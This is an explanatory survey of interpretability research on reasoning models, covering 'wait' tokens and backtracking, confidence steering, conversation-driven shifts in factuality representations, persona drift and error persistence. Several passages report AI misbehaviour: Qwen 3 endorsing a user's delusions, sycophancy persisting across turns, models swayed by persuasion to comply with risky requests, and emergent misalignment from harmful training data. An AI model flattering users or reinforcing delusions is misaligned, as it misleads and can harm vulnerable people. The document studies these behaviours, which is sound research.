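Hwang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct answer through each text. They cut the reasoning at many points, asked the model to answer immediately, and multiplied the probabilities it gave to the correct answer's digits. In successful reasoning, this probability usually jumps at some point instead of climbing steadily. They located the jump at the point where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

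"Wait" occurs both before and after the leap. Before the leap, it tends to open a reconsideration ("Wait, but actually ..."), and afterward it tends to open a check of an answer the model already has ("Wait, but let me double-check ..."). Many of the earlier uses come shortly before the leap, but this is limited evidence that the word brings the leap on, because every use in this group is followed by a leap by definition. Their distance from the leap would need to be compared with that of ordinary words.

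Comparing two models gives stronger evidence. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 reasoning examples, and s1.1-32B, which has the same base model, on only about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the leap, but each one was only about a quarter as likely to be followed by a large rise in the answer's probability. So the word alone can't produce the leap, and what the model has learned to do after writing it must matter too. Hwang and colleagues call their analyses correlational and say that testing the function of "wait" would require intervening on individual occurrences.

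### Altering the state before the word

Researchers can directly change the hidden state before "wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model gives up a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and tries another. They had GPT-4o mark where R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtracked in 300 texts. They averaged the layer-10 hidden states near those places and subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector. The best vectors came from states 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, rather than at the backtracking itself. Those tokens are usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

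Adding the vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. A vector computed from the original Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning training, worked about as well on the reasoning model, but neither vector made Llama-3.1-8B itself backtrack. The Llama-derived vector is barely aligned with the output directions for "wait" and "but", so it does not simply raise the scores of those words, and later layers must turn it into backtracking.

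However, the presence of this direction does not determine whether the model backtracks. Ward and colleagues found it in the hidden states at most tokens, and they also found cases of backtracking without it. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more frequent, though their vector had a much larger effect.

Troitskii and colleagues worked with the last state before the word in the same model. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features, few of them active at a time. For each of 32,768 features they estimated how much the probability of "wait" would fall without it:

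$$m_j = p(\text{wait}) - p(\text{wait} \mid f_j = 0)$$

The researchers then steered the model with the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many of the features that raised it only made the model write "wait wait wait", so they may do little more than produce the word. The features that lowered it had more varied effects. On a question about three primes that add up to 100, one made the model wrap up, and reversing that feature made the model try again. Another sent the model back to the beginning of the problem, and a third made it repeat that it did not know.

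These continuations all come from a single prompt, and the researchers kept steering at every new token, so the change of course could come from steering during the new text rather than from the state before "wait". In a larger test on 100 maths problems, they steered only the first 100 tokens with each of four features. Answers became 21% to 45% longer, while accuracy stayed near the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth.

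*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) connected these states to the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers looked at points where a model has just stated an answer and might stop. Three 32-billion-parameter models stated an answer about eight times per question, although 84% to 89% of their reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer. After each such sentence, the researchers added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read off the rating. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence vector.

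They then removed the question about confidence and added the vector to the hidden state at the last token of the answer sentence. The probability that the next token would be "wait", "but", "hmm" or a similar word fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting the vector raised it by 36 to 42 points. The logit lens maps the vector for one of the models, Olmo 3, to words like "flawless" in one direction and "questionable" in the other, not to "wait" itself.

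This is good evidence that the state can lead to the word, because the researchers changed the state before the model wrote the word. It doesn't show how much this direction matters without steering. In two of the three models, the hidden state's position along the confidence direction in unaltered text correlated with whether the model stopped (0.49 and 0.64), but the third model showed no correlation. Cheng and colleagues also point out that models sometimes stop without sounding confident, remarking instead on how much time they have spent.

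### Altering the text

A word can also affect later hidden states. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, took 100 answers by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that did not contain "wait" and inserted the word once in each. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" was about 100 times higher than before. For a rare word, a hundredfold increase means its score rose by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix is fixed, so the hidden states at those positions must have changed.

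The change is harder to interpret. A word that has just occurred is often more likely to occur again, and Ding and colleagues do not report the same test with a different word. A very low probability can also remain low after a hundredfold increase.

They see it as part of a "thinking trap", in which one check leads to another. A reasoning model can generate thousands of tokens even for a question like 9900 + 1. In 6,023 answers by the same model, the wrong ones contained twice as many thinking tokens as the right ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the figures from Hwang and colleagues, because hard problems may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

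Cheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the text and the hidden state interact. They compared two changes at points where the model had stated an answer and was about to backtrack. One added a sentence that confidently restated the answer. The other left the text alone and added the confidence vector to the hidden state at one token. The table gives the changes as percentages against each model's baseline.

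| Model | Backtracking word next: sentence | Backtracking word next: vector | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens: sentence | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.7 | −47.9 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −13.9 | −70.3 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −31.0 | −70.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

The vector had far more effect on the next word, but the sentence did more to end the reasoning. Some of the sentence's effect comes from simply repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence that repeated it also made an early end 6% to 24% more likely. Tone also matters. When the model was about to stop, replacing its answer sentence with a hesitant one made a backtracking word 30% to 33% more likely. Written words therefore change the state, which in turn affects the next word.

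A single opening word can also affect the whole step that follows. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to sort the reasoning steps of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, by purpose. Steps that began with "wait" were consistently reflections on earlier work, and steps that began with "then" were mostly plain statements. This might be partly circular if DeepSeek-V3's input included the opening words. And since the 1.5B model generated "wait" itself, its state may have been leading to a reflection anyway.

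Choosing the opening words for the model avoids that problem. When Ling and colleagues let a larger model choose only the first token of each step, which came to 2.9% of the output, the smaller model's average accuracy rose by 6.2%. When they drew the openers at random from a small set, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points for the 1.5B model and 4.3 points for the 7B model. Ling and colleagues conclude that the accuracy and length of an answer depend heavily on which opening words the model uses.

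### Blocking the words

If a model depends on these words, it should do worse without them. Qian and colleagues set the probability of some thinking tokens to zero and tested the models on three sets of maths problems. Accuracy fell considerably, while blocking the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little or no effect.

Random tokens are a weak control. A vocabulary has more than 100,000 entries, most of which would never appear in a maths answer, so blocking a handful of them changes almost nothing. Blocking words as common as the thinking tokens would be a fairer comparison. The blocked words may also have included "The" and "To", because the researchers counted every word they found at a peak as a thinking token. Blocking "The" causes problems unrelated to reflection. The decline was also uneven. With "Wait" blocked, a model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and its score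 could go up slightly.

Other researchers found smaller losses or none. Ding and colleagues penalised "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and similar words in the 1.5B model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same at every level of difficulty, and its answers were about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) proposes banning 15 words that are frequent in QwQ-32B's reasoning to save computation. Ling and colleagues retested that method on two smaller models. The table shows Hwang and colleagues' results in the first three rows and Ling and colleagues' results in the last two. Each figure is an average over several sets of questions.

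| Model | Blocked words | Accuracy without blocking | Accuracy with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In", "If" | 81.0% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | "This", "If", "In", "The", "Alternatively" | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| s1.1-32B | "Alternatively", "Wait", "Given", "If", "In" | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and others | 51.0% | 51.0% |
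| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and others | 63.7% | 65.1% |

The gain in the last row comes almost entirely from two problems in a competition set of 40. A limit on length also helps explain why the small models lost nothing. Ling and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, and a model that checks less is more likely to finish within the limit. In Ding and colleagues' study, excessive reflection or running out of space accounted for 86% of failures with the words and 37% without them. These results show that much of the checking is unnecessary when space is short, but not that a model with plenty of space would do as well without it.

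"Wait" is more common in wrong answers, but it seems to be a response to difficulty that sometimes helps, rather than the source of the errors. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the group of words that includes "wait" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model's score fell by 3.7 points. If "wait" were causing the errors, blocking it should have raised the score. Separately blocking the words that are more common in right answers, such as "therefore", lowered the score by only 0.8 points. In s1.1-32B, which learned from only 1,000 examples, blocking either group raised the score.

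A model can also reverse its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that, like Coconut, reason by passing hidden states forward instead of writing tokens. The researchers tracked the most probable answer at each step. They counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three consecutive steps, and a different answer later led for at least three and became the final one. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. In these models, at least, the leading answer changes systematically without a written "wait" to cause the change.

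## How far do representations shift over a long conversation?

The changes described so far happen within one answer. A conversation can run to dozens of turns, so a question asked at the end has a very different context from the same question asked at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction that separates true from false answers at the start still does so at the end. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the true and false answers had often switched sides.

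### A probe for factuality

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. To balance "yes" and "no" answers, they had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", are unrelated to the conversation. Topic questions are about its subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) in a conversation about machine consciousness.

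For each question they put first one answer and then the other into the model's mouth, and saved the hidden state at the token "Yes" or "No". The model has already read the answer at that point, whether or not it would have given it. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions. It gives each state a score $\phi(q,a)$, which is high when the state resembles those of factual answers. If $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one, the margin is

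$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores:

| Question | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in space, before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Sound in space, after it | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Qualia, before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Qualia, after it | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The margin falls from 7 to 2. It stays positive even though the qualia question has reversed, so it makes sense to compute it separately for generic and topic questions, as the researchers did. The margin also doesn't capture shifts that affect both answers equally. In the sound question, for example, both scores drop by 1 and the difference stays the same. The real conversation about consciousness produced some shift of this kind, pushing all answers towards "non-factual".

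### Opposite day

The researchers first tried a short game in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two scripted examples follow, including one in which the model agrees that the Earth is larger than the sun. After these three turns, science questions kept out of training reversed along the probe's direction, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both effects appeared in Qwen3 14B as well. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

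The probe had probably learned to detect which answer is expected of the model, which in ordinary conversation is also the true one. The game is unlikely to have changed what the model has learned about the sun. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data, still labelled with the true answers. A direction that tracks only the expected answer fails on those examples, so training has to find one that works with and without the game. They used this new probe for the rest of the study. It accounts for an openly declared game, but in a longer conversation the expected answer may differ from the true one for other reasons.

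### What reversed and what stayed

One of the two main conversations was a published exchange with another model about its consciousness. Since the right answers to questions about consciousness are open to dispute, the researchers also used a role play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They placed both conversations in Gemma's context as if Gemma had taken part. A conversation that Gemma did generate gave a similar result.

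In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was, while the margin for topic questions became negative. The reversal shows up about a third of the way through the layers, as soon as the probe works at all, and persists in the layers above. Gemma's own answers changed along with its hidden states:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
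| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

A confused model would get about half of the yes/no questions right. A score of 0% means Gemma always gave the answer that fits the role play. One would also expect the drop on identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", after a script in which the model calls itself a god.

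The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change. The smallest model also makes less use of long contexts, so size itself may not explain the difference.

The researchers then tried steering with a direction, found in the hidden state just before the answer, that predicts whether the right answer is "yes". With no prior conversation, adding this vector pushed Gemma towards "yes" on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same vector pushed it towards "no". On the consciousness questions, the vector had much the same effect before and after. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may have the opposite effect in another. But this experiment altered states at a different position from those with the reversed margins, which come after the answer. Lampinen and colleagues say they could not readily test whether those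 later states affect what the model writes.

### A changed belief or a changed role

The reversal has two possible explanations. The conversation may have changed what the model treats as true about consciousness or chakras, which many papers call a change of belief. Or the hidden states may now reflect what the character in the conversation would say, while the information behind the earlier answers is still available. Lampinen and colleagues favour the second explanation.

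The researchers' best evidence is a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. If these swings were changes of belief, the model's belief would have changed with every message. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. In that exchange, the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved much of the way back, though it stayed below zero. The margin on generic questions also shrank, which the researchers had not expected.

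Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for science fiction and the assistant's turn contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun, scores for related questions hardly moved. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, becoming conscious had somewhat more effect, but still far less than the conversations. So the content alone does not produce the reversal. It seems to matter whether the assistant makes the claims in its own voice.

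The stability of generic facts helps less in choosing between the two readings, because someone who really changed their mind about chakras would also keep their views on whether sound travels in space.

The questions used to measure a shift could cause part of it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this objection to a study of guessing games, in which researchers stopped a game at various turns and asked the model which secret it had chosen. The answer changed over time, and the researchers took this as a change in a belief the model already held. But the added question is new input and can itself produce a new state. Lampinen and colleagues accept that their questions might have this effect. They asked the same questions with and without the conversation, so the questions alone can't explain the difference, but the reversed state may not have existed until someone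 asked.

### Changes in what models say and do

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured answers and actions, not hidden states. They asked a model for its position, then asked again after it had debated another model, faced a persuader, read long texts or done research. The debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests, while the reading and research concerned political questions. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

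| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |

The figures for debate are large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. For the risky requests, they picked cases where one model of a pair complied and the other refused, so each pair started out disagreeing. Random variation probably explains little of the 13.5% of positions that GPT-5 changed after reading, since it changed only 1.7% on the same questions after research.

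Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions, such as which tool to use for a task, where each option implied a position. After a debate, 40.6% of GPT-5's choices changed. A change of belief could explain this, but so could playing a character, since a model can choose actions as well as words to fit a character.

Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most relevant to each question, which should reduce the shift if the models had learned facts from the texts. With 200 sentences masked, DeepSeek's shift after conservative texts fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, but after progressive texts it rose from 10.0% to 27.8%. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. That would fit the role reading, but each figure is based on only about 30 combinations of text and question, so the test is weak evidence.

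### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compare role and belief more directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, most of them historical. For Charles Darwin, they collected false statements that he would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same subjects that he would have rejected. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the model's hidden state at the end of each Darwin statement.

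A prompt describing a character was enough to make the model identify itself as that character every time. False statements that the character would accept still scored close to other false statements, though they shifted slightly toward the character's view for all 15 characters. Adding up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life to the context also had only a small effect.

Even training the model on 300 answers in character changed little. It raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When the researchers had this model assert one of these beliefs and then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", it stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. For comparison, they trained another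 copy on harmful data of a kind that makes a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. This raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model stood by false statements 56% of the time. However, this training changed the model's weights, which a conversation does not do.

These results support the role reading but make the reversal in Gemma harder to explain, because playing Darwin barely moves a truth probe while a conversation about chakras reverses one. The studies use different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues read the state at the end of a whole statement, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at a one-word answer. Perhaps the state at "Yes" mostly reflects whether this speaker would say yes. Whose turn the statement is in probably doesn't explain the difference, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they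 moved the statements from the user's turn to the model's. Applying both probes to the same conversation would help settle this.

### A belief about which role applies

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) combine the two readings in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their account, the "belief" is about which concept applies in the current context, and in most of their experiments that concept is a persona. Each example in the context counts as evidence for the persona, and a steering vector acts like a change in the persona's prior probability.

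Suppose the context contains $N$ examples of answers that fit persona $c$, and a researcher adds a steering vector with strength $m$. The log odds in favour of the persona are then

$$\log \frac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ stands for the odds without examples or steering, $a$ and $\gamma$ for the strength of the two influences, and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. Take $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, with no steering. The persona has a probability of 2% at the start, 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. A steering vector with $a\,m = 2$ moves the halfway point from 16 examples to 4. Steady accumulation of evidence can therefore look like a sudden change in behaviour.

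Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with personas such as psychopathy and moral nihilism. They filled the context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the persona's answer. They then fitted the four constants and predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.98.

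The correlation shows that the formula describes the answers well, but the network may not carry out this calculation. The theory can explain Lampinen and colleagues' results. An assistant turn that claims divinity is strong evidence about how this assistant talks, while a story the user asked for is weak evidence, and each new speaker in an argument calls for a different persona. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test stories or arguments, so this explanation extends their theory.

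### Drifting away from the assistant

The most important persona in practice is the helpful assistant that developers train models to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction, or axis, that measures how close a model is to this persona. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states over each role's answers. They then computed the axis by subtracting the average over all roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

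They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the assistant's usual range when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

To test whether the position on the axis affects behaviour, the researchers set a lower limit on it. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ the limit, they replaced each hidden state $h$ in several layers with

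$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If a state's projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ is 2 and the limit is 5, the cap adds 3 units of $v$; it leaves states above the limit unchanged. With this cap, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to prompts that ask for a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had endorsed a user's delusions about having awakened it. Given the same user messages with the cap in place, the model hedged and did not encourage the delusion. Since only the hidden states were altered, this is causal evidence that position on the axis affects what the model writes.

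The cause of a model's movement along the axis is less certain. Lu and colleagues could predict much of the variation in the next reply's position from the text of the user's latest message alone ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but little of the change since the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). They conclude that the position depends most on the latest message, not on the model's previous position.

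The two figures don't separate these influences very well. If only the latest message mattered and each message were unrelated to the last, the latest message should explain about half as much of the change in position as of the position itself, an $R^2$ of roughly 0.27 to 0.38. The observed $R^2$ for the change is only 0.10, probably because messages in the same conversation resemble each other. If so, part of the latest message's apparent effect may come from earlier messages that were similar to it.

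One example conversation suggests that the model's internal state responds quickly to the user. A prompt to play a broker of inside information moved Qwen far from the assistant persona. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen returned to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

### Do errors persist from turn to turn?

A model that has given one wrong answer might be more likely to give another. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, call their method for measuring this History-Echoes. They gave three open models series of preset questions, arranged so that neighbouring questions were similar, and recorded whether each answer contained a hallucination (here, any wrong answer), a refusal or sycophancy, which means going along with the user. They added the probability that a behaviour continues to the probability that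 its absence continues:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = P(+\mid +) + P(-\mid -) = 1 + \big[P(+\mid +) - P(+\mid -)\big]$$

A sum of 1 means that the previous answer makes no difference. The average was 1.31.

However, if two similar questions are both hard, the model may get both wrong without the first error affecting the second. The researchers therefore also compared answers to the same question after different previous answers, but only for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how much of the difference remained in this comparison.

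| Behaviour and question set | Rate if it occurred last turn | Rate if it did not | Difference | Difference with the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 12 points | 3 points |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 12 points | 3 points |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 57 points | 17 points |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 59 points | 5 points |
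| Sycophancy, user is right | 55% | 23% | 32 points | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 25% | 11% | 14 points | 13 points |

The comparison isn't exact, because the first three columns average over three models. Still, refusals and errors seem to persist mostly because similar questions follow one another, which seems to explain less of the persistence of sycophancy.

Simhi and colleagues link persistence to the geometry of hidden states and describe the model as "geometrically trapped" by its history. At the first token of each answer, they measured the angle between the average state with a behaviour and the average state without it. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with more persistence (a rank correlation of 0.78).

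This is a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether persistence would change. The 18 points also fall into three clusters, one for each behaviour, so there are fewer than 18 independent cases. Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, and a different first token is enough to produce a different hidden state. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, the angles stayed about the same but most of the persistence disappeared, so a wide angle isn't enough to make a behaviour persist.

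In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that drifting hidden states lead to hallucinations. They asked six small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, over 16 rounds. The first round had no added context, and each later round added a snippet written by GPT-4o that was either irrelevant or relevant with subtle errors. With relevant snippets, the hallucination rate of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 78% to 90%. With irrelevant ones, every model's rate reached 100% within five rounds.

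Changing the context could alter both the hidden states and the answers without one causing the other, so the design can't support the causal claim. Hidden-state drift and hallucination rates also don't always rise together. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the distance from the starting state fell from 0.139 to 0.067 over the rounds with irrelevant snippets, while hallucinations rose from 90% to 100%. The paper also reports that attention "locks" once a measure of its change settles near 0.69. That value is close to the measure's maximum ($\ln 2 \approx 0.693$), and all six models approach it in nearly identical steps, so the settling probably reflects the growing length of the text.

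The hallucination rates themselves are doubtful. From the seventh round on, all six models have the same score, to four decimal places, for similarity to the reference answers. This could happen if the scoring program was reading the snippets instead of the models' answers. Two unrelated models also have identical results on all ten measures in rounds 7 and 15. These problems make the study an unreliable source for how much models drift or how often they hallucinate.

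### Whose words bring on the shift?

In most of these experiments, the tested model did not write the text that caused the shift. It did not write the snippets from GPT-4o or the political texts in Geng and colleagues' reading task. In the research task, where the context was largely the model's own notes and summaries, its stated positions changed less. The contexts in Lampinen and colleagues' and Bigelow and colleagues' work include turns in the assistant's voice, but in the main experiments the researchers supplied these together with the user's turns, so their effects can't be separated.

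The user's influence is clearest in the work on personas, including the results on the assistant axis. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports on 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic or diplomatic. The model's hidden states moved towards the user's personality without any instruction to do so. The differences were large, at 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations.

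The best evidence here on the effect of the model's own words is the last column of the table on persistence, where the question stays the same and the model's previous answer differs. The effect ranges from 3 to 20 percentage points. Some of it may come from the user's words, because earlier questions in the conversations may also have differed.

Models can also drift when two copies of the same model talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B moved away from its assigned persona within eight rounds. The 2024 study's explanation was that attention to the opening instructions declined, which fits the earlier arithmetic of attention over long texts. But each copy receives the other's messages as if they came from a user, so even this setup doesn't separate the effect of a model's own turns from the effect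 of replying to someone.

*ContextEcho* (2026) examined persona drift in 23 leading models during long coding sessions. Some drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves, and a single corrective "anchor" largely restored the usual assistant manner. All the models were continuing a session that another model had written. Whether they would drift the same way after a long session of their own remains untested.

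## Does it matter whether the model wrote the text itself?

Many of the experiments in the last section used replayed text, which researchers place in a model's context as if the model had written it. Their results apply to on-policy text, which the model did generate, only if the model processes both in the same way. In one sense it has to, because a forward pass applies fixed weights to token identities and positions, and neither records where a token came from.

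### The same tokens give the same states

Suppose a model writes "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of", and a researcher later pastes the whole sentence into an empty context. All the hidden states and cached keys and values will match those from the first run, apart from rounding differences, because the computation at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it.

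The argument requires the same tokens, and the same text can be split into different tokens. A model could write "northeastern" as "north" and "eastern", while the software might split the pasted word into the four pieces mentioned earlier. Chat software may also add formatting markers or drop the model's reasoning from earlier turns.

Authorship can therefore matter only through which tokens appear, how they are formatted and how likely the model found them. The last of these leaves a statistical trace. If the model gave a token the probability $p$, its surprise at that token is $-\ln p$. The average surprise depends on who chooses the tokens:

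$$\text{model's own samples: } -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v), \qquad \text{another writer: } -\sum_v q(v)\ln p(v)$$

where $q$ stands for the other writer's probabilities. The left-hand quantity is the entropy of the model's prediction. Take a model that gives one word a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1. On its own samples the average surprise is 0.33 nats. If another writer picks each word half the time, it is 1.20 nats. Over 100 such choices the totals are about 33 and 120, a difference that later positions could detect, since both the predictions and the chosen tokens are within reach of attention. But a writer with the same probabilities as the model would leave no trace at all.

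### A replayed conversation and a real one

Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, to test whether it mattered that another model had written the original replies. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made it necessary. The factuality probe again reversed on questions about consciousness. They take this as further support for the role interpretation, since the reversal occurs whether the model writes the replies or only reads them.

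This result doesn't follow from the identity argument, because Gemma's replies were not the same tokens as the script. The test shows that two versions of a conversation, with similar content but different wording, had similar effects. It covers only one conversation, though, and the user's messages were nearly the same in both versions, so they may have caused much of the shift.

### Two models read each other's answers

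Wang and colleagues found a result that at first seems to suggest the opposite. They had Qwen3-14B and a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, write answers to the picture captions. Each model then read both sets of answers, and the researchers measured how well its hidden states aligned with the vision model. The table shows how alignment changed as they averaged over more of each answer.

| Reader | Qwen3's answers | OLMo3's answers |
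|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | alignment keeps rising | alignment rises, then falls |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | higher alignment than on its own answers | alignment benefits from averaging |

The phases described earlier, from preamble to caption-specific response, disappeared whenever one of these models read the other's text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the phases depend on how a model processes its own generated tokens.

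Their further tests suggest that a model doesn't need to have written the text for the phases to appear. The phases stayed very similar when they paired Qwen3-14B with its smaller relative Qwen3-8B, so that one model read what the other had written. When gpt-oss-20B, a model from another developer, read Qwen3-14B's answers, the curves differed more and alignment did not rise steadily. The phases seem to depend on how closely the model reading the text resembles the one that wrote it.

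The researchers suggest that Qwen3's alignment falls on OLMo3's text because that text contains errors. For example, OLMo3 wrote that the Poolbeg power station was probably in Canada, near Toronto, whereas Qwen3 correctly placed it in Dublin. Errors like this in later tokens may conflict with what Qwen3 learned in training. Another possible explanation is that OLMo3's later text contains less about the scene, so averaging in the states it produces dilutes the better ones. Correcting the errors and having Qwen3 read the answers again would help to decide between these explanations. OLMo3 aligns better on Qwen3's text than on its own, so a model's own text does not always produce its best alignment.

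These results are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Lampinen and colleagues tested which side of a single direction the answers fall on, and another model's script can call for the same role as Gemma's own replies. Alignment, the measure used here, depends on how the captions are grouped, so factual details affect it much more. The cross-model test also changes more than who wrote the text. Giving Qwen3 OLMo3's answers instead of its own changes the text and how well it fits Qwen3's knowledge, while having OLMo3 read Qwen3's answers instead of Qwen3 changes the weights. Neither study changes the author while keeping the tokens and weights the same, which would have no effect according to the identity argument.

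### Signs of surprise in the hidden states

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models respond to how likely they found a text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 questions, while the researchers measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Entropy was lowest on Llama's own answers, whether these appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat format. The gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

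All five models showed the same pattern when each read every model's answers. This makes it unlikely that Llama's answers are just easier to predict. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

The base version of Llama, which has not been trained to be an assistant, showed no gap on the same texts. That comparison is weak because the base model had written none of them. A better comparison uses four versions of OLMo-3 32B from successive stages of training, each reading its own text. The base version again showed no gap. After training on example answers, a gap appeared only in the assistant's turn. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared in the other formats.

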